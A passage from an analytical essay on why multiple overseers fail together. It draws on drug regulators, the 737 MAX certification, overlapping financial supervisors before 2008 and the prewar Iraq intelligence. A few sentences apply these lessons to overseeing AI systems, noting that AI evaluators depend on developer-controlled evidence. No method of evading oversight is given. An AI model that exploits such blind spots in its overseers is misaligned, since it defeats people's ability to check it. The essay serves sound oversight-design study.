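Ximelagatran, a pill to prevent blood clots, comes closer to a disagreement between two reviewers. AstraZeneca had tested it in a programme of more than 30,000 patients, and some European countries allowed it for people having a hip or knee replaced. In the United States, the company sought approval for use after knee replacement and for two long-term uses, including preventing strokes in people with an irregular heartbeat.

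On 10 September 2004 the FDA's outside advisers rejected all three proposed uses. They voted 11–1 and 10–1, with one abstention, against the long-term uses, as BioCentury's *Exanta strikes out* (2004) reports. Their main worry was that about one patient in 2,000 might develop liver failure, according to Healio (2004). AstraZeneca announced on 8 October that the FDA had found the drug "not approvable".

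AstraZeneca withdrew ximelagatran from every market in February 2006. The European Medicines Agency's *AstraZeneca withdraws its application for Ximelagatran 36-mg film-coated tablets* (2006) cites a new report of severe liver injury during treatment that lasted more than 11 days as the reason.

European regulators had never approved the long-term uses, so this vindicates the FDA less than it seems to. AstraZeneca did not apply to the European agency for the stroke use until December 2005, and the agency was still considering the application. The two sides did disagree about use after surgery. Even there, Steven Nissen, a cardiologist on the American panel, accepted that short treatment carried less risk, but he was concerned about "duration creep", in which patients take a drug for longer than intended. Two regulators could read the same trials and still differ on this, because it is a judgement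 about how doctors and patients behave.

The nine European countries where the drug was on sale had authorised it through *mutual recognition*, a procedure in which one country's regulator assesses a medicine and the others normally accept the result. The drug had therefore not necessarily passed nine full reviews.

Rimonabant, an obesity drug from Sanofi-Aventis, went on sale in Europe in June 2006 with a warning about depression. The FDA's advisers opposed it in 2007, and it was never sold in the United States. The Los Angeles Times' *Bad news for anti-obesity drug Acomplia* (2008) attributes the American decision to safety concerns.

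In July 2007 European regulators advised doctors not to give rimonabant to people who had major depression or were taking antidepressants. In October 2008 the European Medicines Agency recommended suspending the drug, after concluding that it roughly doubled the risk of psychiatric disorders and that serious ones might be more common among ordinary patients than in the original trials. Patients also tended to stop taking it early, so it did less good than the trials had suggested.

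Both sides knew about the psychiatric risk. European regulators thought for two years that warnings could keep it acceptable, and the American advisers did not. A second overseer can therefore be useful even if it finds nothing new, because it may judge the same risk differently.

### When the FDA was less strict

Elevidys is a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a genetic disease that wastes the muscles. The FDA had already approved it when the European agency recommended refusing it on 24 July 2025. Beaney (2025) explains in *CHMP rejects Elevidys in latest setback for Sarepta* that the main trial had failed to show an effect on patients' movement after 12 months. The European agency therefore objected that the treatment had not been shown to work, not that it posed a danger the FDA had missed.

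Regulators may often differ in this way. *The philosophy of pharmaceutical regulation* cites research suggesting that the FDA is more willing than its European counterpart to accept the uncertainty of trials without a comparison group.

Some disagreements may also be close calls that either regulator could have decided differently. When the European agency announced its opinion on Elevidys, it also reversed its refusal of Kisunla, Eli Lilly's Alzheimer's drug, after re-examining the file (Moran, 2025, *CHMP rejects Sarepta's Elevidys, changes mind on Lilly's Kisunla*). If one agency can reach two verdicts on the same drug, a different verdict from a second agency doesn't prove that the second has better methods.

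### What the trials never measured

Separate reviews of the same data cannot reveal a harm that does not appear in it. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 2,000 and the company tests it on 1,000 people, there is a 61% chance that none of them develops liver failure. If none does, ten regulators who read the results will all find no cases, however independent their staff are. The company would have to test about 6,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

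A regulator can overcome this problem only by asking for new evidence, as Kelsey did when she asked about pregnancy. An AI overseer that relies on the developer's tests has the same problem, and the developer controls much of the evidence the overseer could ask for.

### How often do regulators disagree?

These cases are a biased sample. People remember a refusal if the drug later did harm in another country. They hear much less about harmful drugs that every regulator approved, or good drugs that one regulator refused. To measure what a second regulator adds, researchers would need to know what share of the dangerous drugs approved by the first was stopped by the second, and how many useful drugs the second stopped or delayed.

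The available comparisons only partly answer this question. *FDA first to global follow-on* looked at cancer drugs that the FDA had approved through its faster procedures and that other regulators approved later. Of 28 European approvals, 19 rested on the same main trials as the FDA's but differed in at least one part of the analysis. Australia's regulator matched the FDA completely in 5 of 18 cases. This supports the idea that regulators share evidence but analyse it separately. The comparison cannot show how often separate analysis led a regulator to reject a drug the FDA had approved, because every drug in it was eventually approved.

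Studies of approval times give some idea of the delay a second review adds. *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA* found that when both agencies approved a drug between 2013 and 2023, the European approval came about a month later on average. The figure is rough because the calculation used only the year of each approval. *FDA and EMA Approvals of New Breast Cancer Drugs* found a far larger gap. The FDA approved 15 of 17 drugs first, and the median difference was 363 days, much of it due to longer European reviews.

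A year's delay can lead to many deaths. If a drug would prevent 500 deaths a year in Europe (an invented figure), approving it a year late results in 500 deaths, and refusing it by mistake results in 500 deaths every year until the regulator changes its mind. A second review that delayed ten such drugs by a year would have to prevent 5,000 deaths from dangerous drugs to make up for the delay.

A country that waits can learn from one that approved a drug earlier. Kelsey's objections delayed thalidomide in America long enough for evidence of its harm to arrive from Germany before the drug went on sale. But the later country learns from harm to patients in the earlier one, so this would not work if every country waited.

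### Relying on another regulator

Many regulators reduce delay through *reliance*, using another regulator's assessment to help reach their own decision. Others share the work, as in Project Orbis, which the FDA launched in 2019. Regulators from several countries, including Australia and Canada, can review the same cancer drug at the same time and discuss it. Each country still makes its own decision.

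Such schemes can bring drugs to patients sooner and save small agencies from repeating routine work. They also make the reviews less independent, because a mistaken argument in the shared discussion can reach every agency at once.

Reliance is riskier when the second regulator doesn't know how much the first one checked. This happened with an aircraft.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX was a new version of an airliner first certified in 1967. Its MCAS software pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was pointing too steeply upwards. A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading made MCAS force the nose down repeatedly.

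The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017 and later invited experts from NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to examine how it had done so. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) found that the FAA had delegated a high percentage of the approvals to Boeing employees acting on the agency's behalf. The FAA had "inadequate awareness" of MCAS, an automated flight control function, and so could not independently assess Boeing's work on it. The review also found signs that the Boeing employees had come under undue pressure.

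The reviewers thought delegation needed closer supervision and that the FAA office responsible had too few specialists. They did not object to delegation itself, which most aviation authorities use.

The rules made the danger of MCAS easier to miss. For a new version of an old aircraft, the FAA reviewed the changes and whatever they affected. The sensors were the same as on the previous model, so nobody had to consider what a bad reading would do now that MCAS relied on them. MCAS became much more powerful during development, but Boeing did not consistently update its safety assessments. Boeing also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the FAA board that decided on pilot training didn't fully understand it.

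European and Canadian regulators also approved the aircraft, but their reviews started from the FAA's. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concentrated on features it had been told were new, such as the engines and cockpit displays. It therefore inherited the FAA's incomplete knowledge of MCAS. EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) says that nobody had adequately highlighted MCAS to the agency as either new or critical.

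Canada's regulator, Transport Canada, came closer to finding the problem when it asked about MCAS in 2016. An official later told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Transport, Infrastructure and Communities that poor communication between Boeing and the FAA had affected the Canadian review. He maintained that approval was the right decision based on the information Canada had been given.

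Transport Canada also had two written concerns about other parts of the flight controls, but it approved the aircraft in June 2017 without resolving them so that Canadian airlines would get their deliveries on time. An agreement between Canada and the United States had encouraged Transport Canada's lighter approach, since one of its aims was to cut the cost of inspections that seemed redundant. Kelsey faced a similar deadline when Merrell wanted to sell thalidomide before Christmas, but she withheld approval while her questions were open.

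Foreign regulators continued to follow the FAA after the first crash. On 7 November 2018 the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for dealing with the fault, and EASA adopted the order the same day. Foreign regulators acted separately only after the second crash. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019, EASA on 12 March, and Canada and the United States on 13 March. FlightGlobal observed that people could at first attribute China's decision to politics, but that this became harder as other countries joined in.

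These regulators knew less about the aircraft than the FAA did, but they didn't need to understand MCAS to see that two new aircraft had crashed in similar ways within five months. Because China could ground the aircraft without waiting for the FAA, its passengers were protected two days sooner. Separate reviews in 2017 might have prevented both crashes, if any had tested what happened when a sensor failed.

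EASA then spent more than 20 months examining the flight controls itself and found a new danger. A fault in one bundle of wires could also have forced the nose down, and Boeing had to separate the wires before the aircraft could fly again. Air Freight News' *Europe pledges full scrutiny of US jets as Max sign off nears* reports that EASA's director told the European Parliament the agency had been reducing its involvement in aircraft approved by the FAA but was no longer doing so. Yet EASA had chosen to examine the wiring rules, among other topics, in its original review, and it had approved the aircraft with this danger present.

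## Why did overlapping financial supervisors miss the risks before 2008?

American financial supervisors relied on each other's reviews much as EASA relied on the FAA's, and in some cases the law required them to. From 2006, a growing number of Americans stopped repaying their mortgages. Banks and investors around the world had bought securities that depended on those repayments, and by September 2008 several of the largest financial firms had failed or needed rescue. Each of the big American banks among them had a federal supervisor, and many had more than one.

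*Financial Regulation* (2004), a report by GAO, the office that investigates federal agencies for Congress, described these supervisors four years before the worst of the crisis. Five federal agencies oversaw banking. The Federal Reserve supervised banks' parent companies, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) national banks, and the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) savings banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insured deposits and supervised some state banks, and a fifth agency oversaw credit unions. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversaw brokers, a separate commission oversaw futures trading, and the states regulated insurance.

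A single firm could face most of the financial supervisors. GAO described a hypothetical company that owned several kinds of bank, a broker, a futures dealer and an insurer. The Federal Reserve would supervise the company as a whole but depend on the other regulators for information about many of its parts, and a 1999 law directed it to rely on them for businesses outside banking. Each agency would mostly examine a different part of the company, so counting the supervisors would overstate the number of checks on any one risk.

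No agency looked at risks across the whole financial system. GAO had already seen the effect of this gap in 1998, when Long-Term Capital Management, a large hedge fund, lost almost 90% of its capital in nine months. Regulators examined firms one at a time and did not notice how poorly banks, brokers and futures firms were managing their risks until the fund nearly collapsed.

### Ratings that many supervisors used

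A credit rating agency is a private company that grades how likely a borrower or a security is to repay. The best grade is triple-A, and low, speculative grades are known as junk. According to the Office of Financial Research's *Replacing Credit Ratings in Financial Regulation* (2016), financial rules for many years used the grades of officially recognised agencies to help decide which investments a firm could hold and how much capital a bank needed. Capital is the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors or other lenders lose anything.

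If a rating agency rated a risky security too highly, a bank could buy it and hold too little capital against it. A supervisor checking whether the bank had enough capital would start from the same rating, so a second supervisor could repeat the calculation correctly and still miss the risk.

Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch dominated the credit rating business, and the firms that issued the securities paid for the ratings. The agencies' combined revenue rose from less than $3 billion in 2002 to more than $6 billion in 2007, mostly from rating complex securities, according to an opening statement published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis* reports that Moody's alone rated $4.7 trillion of mortgage securities between 2000 and 2007.

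The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which examined the causes of the crisis for the American government, called the three credit rating agencies "key enablers of the financial meltdown". It found that Moody's had used flawed models, had too few staff despite record profits and faced pressure from the firms that paid it. Moody's gave triple-A ratings to thousands of mortgage securities, while only six private companies in the United States held that rating at the time of the inquiry.

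The commission called the results of Moody's 2006 ratings disastrous. A Senate subcommittee's *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* reports that Moody's and Standard & Poor's eventually cut the vast majority of their triple-A ratings on mortgage securities to junk.

The rating agencies also corrected their mistakes suddenly. On one day in January 2008, Standard & Poor's downgraded, or warned that it might downgrade, more than 6,300 mortgage securities and 1,900 complex securities built from them. The Senate subcommittee found that the mass downgrades triggered sales of assets that had lost their investment grade. Firms that had relied on the same ratings when buying now had the same reason to sell, and their sales pushed prices down further.

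### Why pooled mortgages looked safe

The ratings relied on models of how often borrowers would default. Banks pooled many mortgages and sold ranked claims on the pool. The lowest-ranked claims took losses first, which protected the highest-ranked ones.

Waldmann's *Find the Mistake* discusses an example from Robert Pozen's *Too Big to Save*. Each mortgage in a pool of 100 has a 5% chance of default, and one security backed by the pool pays out unless ten or more borrowers default. If the defaults are independent, the security has only a 2.8% chance of failing, so it is safer than any of the mortgages in the pool.

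A bank could then pool these securities into a *collateralized debt obligation*, or CDO. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, CDOs created demand for the lower-rated securities, which had been hard to sell. Suppose a bank takes 100 securities like the one above, each from a different pool, and creates a CDO security that pays out unless ten or more of them fail. If those failures are also independent, the CDO security fails about 0.05% of the time.

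As the table shows, this safety quickly disappears when the assumptions are slightly wrong. The third row uses invented numbers and assumes that a national housing slump hits the loans from one year in 20. During a slump 24% of borrowers default, and otherwise 4% do, so the average default rate is still 5%.

| Assumption | One mortgage defaults | First security fails | CDO security fails |
|---|---|---|---|
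| Independent defaults | 5% | 2.8% | 0.05% |
| Independent, but slightly more common | 6% | 7.8% | 25% |
| Same average, with occasional slumps | 5% | 5.6% | 5% |
| Calm years only | 4% | 0.7% | Almost 0% |

Including slumps makes the CDO security about 90 times as likely to fail as in the first row, and no safer than a single mortgage. Pooling protects investors when borrowers lose their jobs at different times, but not when house prices fall across the country. Multiplying the miss rates of overseers who share a blind spot is the same mistake, because it treats their failures as independent.

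An analyst who studied ten years of loans would have a 60% chance of seeing no slump. In that case, the records would support the last row of the table, and a second analyst using a different model on the same records would probably agree. Much the same happened before 2008, when modelers assumed that losses in one region would be offset elsewhere, but the mortgage securities turned out to be highly correlated.

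In a 2009 article, the finance scholars Coval, Jurek and Stafford concluded that most such securities could have earned high ratings only if the agencies were extraordinarily confident in their estimates of default risk and correlation. They showed that modest errors in those estimates could give a triple-A security a substantial chance of default.

Supervisors were also reassured. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that officials thought the financial system had spread its risks when it had actually concentrated them.

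### Washington Mutual

Washington Mutual (WaMu) was a savings bank with about $300 billion in assets. Its main supervisor was the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS). The FDIC, which would have to repay depositors if the bank failed, was meant to assess the risk independently. *Evaluation of Federal Regulatory Oversight of Washington Mutual Bank* (2010), by the Treasury and FDIC Offices of Inspector General, describes what each agency knew and did.

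In 2005 WaMu moved away from ordinary fixed-rate mortgages towards riskier loans it expected to be much more profitable. Many borrowers could choose a monthly payment too small to cover the interest, so their debt grew. On about 73% of these loans, borrowers stated their income without having to prove it. WaMu had 14 employees to oversee more than 34,000 outside mortgage brokers.

Examiners at the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) spent about 30,000 hours a year on Washington Mutual (WaMu) by the middle of the decade and recorded 545 findings between 2003 and 2008, many about careless lending. Yet from 2001 to 2007 OTS gave the bank an overall rating of 2, or "fundamentally sound", on a scale from 1 (best) to 5. Examiners said it would have been hard to lower the rating for the quality of WaMu's loans while the bank was making money and borrowers were repaying, although OTS had warned them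 in its handbook not to treat profits as proof that loans were safe. OTS also relied largely on WaMu's records to track whether the bank had fixed the problems.

The FDIC kept a separate risk grade for large banks, from A (low concern) to E (serious concern). Its analysts lowered WaMu's grade in 2004, four years before the bank failed. But FDIC regulations based the bank's insurance premium on its OTS rating and capital, not on the FDIC's own grade.

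| Date | OTS rating | FDIC's own grade | Category used for the premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2003 | 2 | B | Safest of nine |
| July 2004 | 2 | B/C | Safest of nine |
| June 2007 | 2 | C | Safest of four |
| March 2008 | 3 | D | Second safest of four |
| June 2008 | 3 | E | Second safest of four |

In June 2008 the FDIC was giving WaMu its worst possible grade while charging it the deposit insurance premium of a fairly safe bank. From 2007 the premium for the safest large banks also depended on their credit ratings from the rating agencies. When FDIC staff considered raising WaMu's premium that autumn, they decided not to, partly because the agencies had just downgraded the bank, which would raise the premium automatically.

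A higher premium would probably not have changed WaMu's behaviour. In the second quarter of 2008, its assessment was about $52 million and it lost $3.2 billion. The OTS rating mattered more because it also determined how closely the FDIC could examine the bank.

Until 2005 the FDIC had supervised a smaller bank in WaMu's group, and its examiners often worked alongside those from OTS. After WaMu absorbed that bank, the FDIC had to follow a 2002 agreement between the agencies, which required it to ask OTS before sending in extra examiners and to show that WaMu was at heightened risk or that its condition was seriously deteriorating. "Heightened risk" meant a rating of 3 or worse, or too little capital. The inspectors general called this logic circular, since the FDIC needed access to find out how risky the bank was. An AI institute that had to prove a model dangerous before testing it would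 have the same problem.

The OTS gave the FDIC only limited access. In 2005 it refused access to an affiliated company that made high-risk loans. In 2006 it rejected the FDIC's request, then relented after two months but told the FDIC to send all its requests for information through the OTS examiner in charge. In 2007 it would not let FDIC examiners read the files on home loans, even though they were worried about careless lending.

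Even with better access, the FDIC might have reached the same rating as OTS in a fully independent examination. The FDIC's own examiners thought the rating of 2 was appropriate, so the agency did not challenge it. The examiners saw the risks but, like OTS, did not think a bank deserved a worse rating until the risks produced losses.

After Countrywide, a mortgage lender that competed with WaMu, nearly collapsed in 2007, the FDIC developed a new model to estimate how much capital a bank would need to survive future losses. By May 2008 FDIC officials believed that WaMu needed another $5 billion, and they disagreed with OTS's plan to rate the bank 3. In August they argued for a 4, which is a worse rating. OTS thought the model's assumptions were faulty, and on 8 September its chief operating officer insisted that regional staff finish their discussions before headquarters took up the dispute.

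The FDIC could have acted alone, but it would normally have had to recommend action to OTS, wait up to 60 days and then persuade its own board, where the director of OTS had a seat. FDIC officials decided it would be easier to keep trying to persuade OTS.

The investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed on 15 September, and depositors withdrew a net $16.7 billion from WaMu over the next eight days. OTS agreed to the lower rating on 18 September and closed the bank on 25 September. The FDIC immediately sold it to JPMorgan Chase for $1.89 billion. The insurance fund lost nothing, but the FDIC had estimated that liquidating WaMu would cost about $41.5 billion, enough to empty the fund.

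### Weak will, lobbying, gaps and ignored warnings

Shared ratings and methods help explain why the FDIC did not make up for OTS's mistakes, but not why OTS let problems it had found continue for five years. Weak will explains that better. OTS took no formal action over WaMu's lending. In March 2008 it asked WaMu's board to pass a resolution addressing the bank's problems, and let a WaMu official draft it. Two regional OTS managers objected that the draft required no specific corrections, but their director approved it.

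OTS also had a financial reason to be lenient with WaMu, which paid 12 to 15% of the fees that funded the agency. The inspectors general didn't say that this influenced OTS's decisions.

In explaining the wider crisis, the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission rejected the view that regulators lacked power, pointing out that the Federal Reserve could have set stricter standards for mortgage lending but did not. It also argued that firms could pick their regulators, in a "race to the weakest supervisor", which suggests that overlap can weaken regulators' will to act. This does not show whether a single regulator would have done better.

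Lobbying is harder to separate from regulators' weak will, because a regulator may be lenient when it expects politicians to side with the industry. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that the industry played a key role in weakening the rules. There is also direct evidence of pressure from WaMu itself. Its chief executive pressed OTS to delay an agreement on correcting the bank's faults, and OTS dropped a requirement for an outside review of the board after WaMu objected.

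Gaps between mandates explain some of the largest losses outside WaMu. In 2000 Congress barred federal and state regulators from overseeing most privately traded derivatives, contracts whose value depends on other assets. The insurer AIG then sold protection against losses on mortgage securities without having to set money aside to pay for them. No supervisor was responsible for overseeing these contracts, so there was no backup that could fail. But gaps explain little about WaMu, which had two federal agencies watching it and an FDIC examiner assigned to it full-time.

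Supervisors also had some warning of the danger. In 2005 OTS examiners warned WaMu that good market conditions might be hiding higher risks, and the Federal Reserve heard warnings about irresponsible lending from many sources. These warnings count against FDIC examiners' claim that nobody could have predicted such a steep fall in house prices. A supervisor could see that a bank should check its borrowers' incomes without predicting when prices would fall, or how far.

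Nobody has measured how much each cause contributed, but the evidence suggests that the main causes varied by failure. Shared ratings and models best explain why so many institutions with different supervisors thought the same securities were safe. At WaMu, reluctance to act and ignored warnings probably mattered most, while the FDIC's dependence on OTS removed the best chance to correct the problem. Another overseer that could only issue warnings would have helped little, since the bank and OTS had already received plenty.

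### Who did better?

The FDIC's analysts recognised the danger at WaMu better than OTS did, though they didn't act on it in time. They had reason to look further ahead because a failure would cost the insurance fund money. A former FDIC chairman observed that OTS wanted to keep WaMu in business, while the FDIC wanted the bank's problems resolved quickly to limit the cost. Having a different stake in the outcome seems to have made the FDIC more useful as a second overseer.

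The Senate subcommittee quotes a WaMu executive who had worked at banks under Canada's supervisor and under the OCC. He found OTS "much more light-handed" than either. One executive's impression is weak evidence, and the OCC had its own failures. Canada's large banks survived the crisis, but they also made different kinds of mortgage, so stricter supervision may not be the main reason.

Some American states might also have done better if federal agencies had let them act. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that the OCC and OTS were caught up in turf wars and prevented state regulators from reining in abusive lending. The states were closer to a separate layer than the FDIC was, because they didn't need an OTS rating to see that a lender was mistreating borrowers.

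### What changed after the crisis

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 abolished OTS and divided its work among the remaining bank regulators. GAO's *Financial Regulation* (2016) found that the act otherwise generally left the fragmented and overlapping regulatory structure unchanged.

The act dealt more directly with the shared ratings. Section 939A required every federal agency to replace the references to credit ratings in its rules with other standards of creditworthiness, as the Federal Reserve explained in a 2011 report to Congress. The Federal Reserve found most of its own references in the capital rules for banks, according to the law firm Orrick.

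Regulators were slow to replace the ratings. The SEC (2014) removed them from rules on brokers' finances, but it kept them in rules against manipulating the price of newly offered securities until 2023 (*Removal of References to Credit Ratings From Regulation M*). The ban also conflicted with capital rules that the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, had approved in 2009, the year before the act. Those rules relied on ratings, so American regulators could no longer adopt them as written, and implementation was delayed (HousingWire, *Dodd-Frank ban on ratings delays U.S. implementing Basel rule*). The law firm Chapman and Cutler notes that external ratings remain an important part of the Basel standards, so supervisors in other countries may still depend on the agencies.

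According to the Office of Financial Research's *Credit Ratings in Financial Regulation* (2016), American agencies replaced credit ratings by writing their own definitions of creditworthiness, requiring firms to use particular models, or hiring other outside organisations to set standards. Each approach has drawbacks. A written definition leaves more to each bank's judgement, so banks' errors are less alike, but a bank can more easily rate its own investments too favourably. A required model treats all firms equally, but any mistake in it affects every firm that has to use it. The SEC's 2023 rule relies on credit risk models, which could fail together if their designers fit them to the same calm years.

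Changing the rules also does not stop investors from using ratings. Mollengarden, in a critique of section 939A, argues that Congress identified the problem as investors' excessive reliance on ratings but responded by changing regulations. De Pascalis (2016), in *Reducing regulatory reliance on credit ratings to address investors' over-reliance*, adds that regulators struggled to find an alternative to ratings that everyone would accept. A bank can still buy a security because Moody's rates it highly, even though its supervisor may no longer use that rating to set the bank's capital requirements.

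The FDIC agreed with its inspector general's criticism. In 2010 it was working on a premium system for large banks that would no longer depend on other agencies' ratings, and negotiating better access to the banks those agencies supervised. These changes addressed its reliance on OTS, but they could not guarantee that FDIC examiners would judge a profitable bank differently from the examiners who had seen it first.

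## Why did many intelligence agencies agree on Iraq's weapons?

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies jointly advised their government that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded the following March and found no active chemical, biological or nuclear weapons programme. Landau had given intelligence as an example of work where duplication might be worthwhile. The agencies had separate staff and different specialities, yet they mostly agreed, and other countries' services made the same mistake.

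The American agencies gave their advice in a National Intelligence Estimate, which states their common view and may include dissents. The table compares the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Key Judgments* (2002) with the findings of the Iraq Survey Group, which searched Iraq after the invasion. The Silberman-Robb Commission, which President Bush appointed, summarises those findings in its *Case Study* (2005).

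| Subject | The agencies' judgement in October 2002 | Findings after the invasion |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Most agencies: Iraq was rebuilding its programme and would probably have a weapon within the decade | No attempt to rebuild after 1991 |
| Biological weapons | Iraq had them, and mobile laboratories to make more | No stockpiles and no mobile laboratories |
| Chemical weapons | Iraq had resumed production and probably held 100 to 500 tonnes | No substantial stocks and no credible sign of production after 1991 |
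| Missiles | Iraq had missiles that exceeded the UN's range limit | Correct |

The agencies mostly erred by reporting weapons that Iraq did not have. Before the Gulf War of 1991, they had badly underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme, and analysts were afraid of being surprised again.

The US agencies also prepared their 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons quickly. They circulated a draft on 23 September, discussed it at a single all-day meeting and approved it on 1 October, without the usual review by outside experts. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) quotes a senior official who thought such experts would only have been "an amen chorus". If he was right, more reviewers would have made the estimate look better supported without making it more accurate.

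### Curveball and the mobile laboratories

Nearly everything the agencies knew about the mobile laboratories came from an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball. As the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'* explains, German intelligence controlled him and passed what he said to the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which sent almost 100 reports to other American agencies.

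The DIA's collectors saw themselves as a "conduit" and did not try to check Curveball, because they thought that was the analysts' job. The CIA's analysts could judge whether the laboratories he described were technically plausible, but the Germans would not let the Americans question him.

Three other people had each provided one report of mobile facilities, so the agencies could attribute the claim to multiple sources. One later retracted his story. American officials never learned who had given the second his information. The third came through the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group. The DIA had issued a notice in May 2002 that he was a fabricator, but it didn't withdraw his report or attach the notice to it, and analysts were using the report again by July.

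There were also warnings about Curveball himself. Satellite pictures showed a wall across the route he said the trailers took. Analysts speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive them. In April 2002 a foreign service told the CIA that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators, though it still believed much of his story.

That autumn a foreign official who had been present when Curveball was questioned told a CIA division chief that Curveball might be making things up. The division chief thought the warning was "no big deal" because he wrongly assumed the agencies had plenty of other evidence.

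Others in his division argued against using Curveball, but the analysts who believed him prevailed. Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the mobile laboratories to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003. The Silberman-Robb Commission found no evidence that CIA leaders had told Powell about the doubts. Curveball claimed to have seen an accident that killed 12 laboratory workers, but investigators later discovered that he had been outside Iraq at the time he said it happened. The CIA withdrew his reports in May 2004.

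By then Curveball's story had also affected the judgement on chemical weapons, so two of the judgements in the table depended partly on the same man. A senior analyst told the commission that he and other chemical weapons specialists had been "drifting" towards the view that Iraq had little left. Curveball changed their minds, because a country that was hiding biological weapons would probably hide chemical ones too.

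### Uranium from Niger

*Circular reporting* occurs when information from one source reaches analysts by several routes and they count each route as a separate source. Unlike people in an information cascade, these analysts use all their evidence, but they don't realise that much of it has the same origin.

In October 2001 a foreign intelligence service told the CIA that Niger planned to send Iraq several tons of uranium. In February 2002 it sent a second report with what it said was the exact text of a sales agreement. The DIA used the CIA's report to write its own paper on the deal. Vice President Cheney read the DIA paper and asked the CIA for its view. The CIA replied, correctly, that the information came only from one foreign service. Without that reply, Cheney might reasonably have thought that two American agencies each had their own evidence of the deal.

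More apparent confirmation came in September 2002, when the British government announced that Iraq had sought uranium from Africa, and in October, when an Italian journalist gave the American embassy in Rome what seemed to be the contract documents. But the documents were forgeries, and the CIA eventually concluded that the foreign service had based its reports on them.

One document mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", though that date was a Friday. The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) warned that month that the papers might not be authentic, but the CIA's weapons analysts did not get copies until months later. President Bush repeated the British claim in his State of the Union address in January 2003. *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (Kerr, 2004) recounts that the UN's nuclear inspectors recognised the forgeries as soon as they examined them and told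 the Security Council on 7 March.

Britain may have had separate evidence. The *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (July 2004), the official British inquiry under Lord Butler, found that "several different sources" had linked a 1999 visit by Iraqi officials to uranium, which made the government's claim "well founded" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2004). However, the former head of Iraq's enrichment programme told American investigators that the visit was to invite Niger's president to Iraq. In June 2003, the CIA decided that without the forgeries it no longer had enough evidence that Iraq had sought uranium abroad.

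The visit also shows how a true detail can make a false story more convincing. American analysts were impressed that the reported deal matched earlier intelligence about the trip, but a forger could have built the story around a real visit. Similarly, satellite pictures confirmed that some of the buildings Curveball described existed. A CIA officer objected that the pictures proved only that he had been there, not that anyone had made weapons there.

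Foreign intelligence services often shared their conclusions but not the identities of their sources. The commission thought this helped explain why so many Western services seemed to agree about Iraq.

### The cost of counting one source four times

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a claim has a 20% chance of being true, and that a source is three times as likely to report it if it is true as if false. The odds start at 1 to 4, and each independent report multiplies them by three. One report raises them to 3 to 4, or a 43% chance. Four independent reports raise them to 81 to 4, or 95%. If the four reports all repeat one source, the chance is still 43%.

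Even a suspicion of copying should greatly reduce the weight given to matching reports. Suppose a source would report the claim 60% of the time if it were true and 20% if it were false, and four matching reports have arrived.

| Chance, before the reports arrive, that all four would repeat one source | Chance that the claim is true |
|---|---|
| 0% | 95% |
| 10% | 67% |
| 50% | 48% |
| 100% | 43% |

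If the claim is false, four independent sources will all report it only about once in 600 times, while one source and three others that copy it will do so one time in five. When four reports make the same false claim, copying is therefore the most likely explanation. A minister who receives four reassuring reports about the imagined virus model should first find out how many of the authors tested it and how many had read the safety team's results.

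### The aluminium tubes

The agencies also disagreed about evidence that was certainly real. In 2001 they learned that Iraq was trying to buy large numbers of strong aluminium tubes, and they obtained samples from a seized shipment. The CIA thought the tubes were for centrifuges to enrich uranium for a bomb. The Energy Department, which employs the government's nuclear experts, thought they were for ordinary 81-millimetre rockets.

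Its experts argued that the tubes were too narrow and thick-walled to make good centrifuges. Iraq wanted enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000 centrifuges, and no country trying to acquire a bomb had ever run so many. The tubes also had exactly the same dimensions and were made of the same alloy as those Iraq had used in its rockets in 1996.

CIA analysts became more confident after the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the government's specialists in conventional weapons, judged the tubes a poor choice for rockets. But the centre's two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of Iraq's rockets, so this second opinion was not based on a comparison of the tubes with those rockets.

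In September 2002 a CIA officer suggested finding the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The agency refused because it had already decided that Iraq's aluminum tubes were for centrifuges. Analysts also treated the price of up to $17.50 a tube as a sign that Iraq wanted them badly, although an American manufacturer quoted the Energy Department $19.27 a tube for less precise ones.

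When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, the CIA called this a cover story. Iraq would probably have said this whether or not it was true, so the claim should have left the analysts about as confident as before, but some treated it as further evidence of a nuclear programme.

### How the agreed text weakened the dissents

The Energy Department and INR were right to dissent on the tubes. Air Force intelligence was also right to doubt that Iraq had designed its small drones mainly to spread chemical or biological agents. If the CIA had written the estimate alone, its readers might not have learned of these doubts. Redundancy had worked as Landau hoped, at least until the agencies had to agree on a text.

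The two dissents on the tubes were not fully independent, because INR accepted the Energy Department's technical judgement. But INR also had its own reasons, including that Iraq had made unusually little effort to keep the purchases secret.

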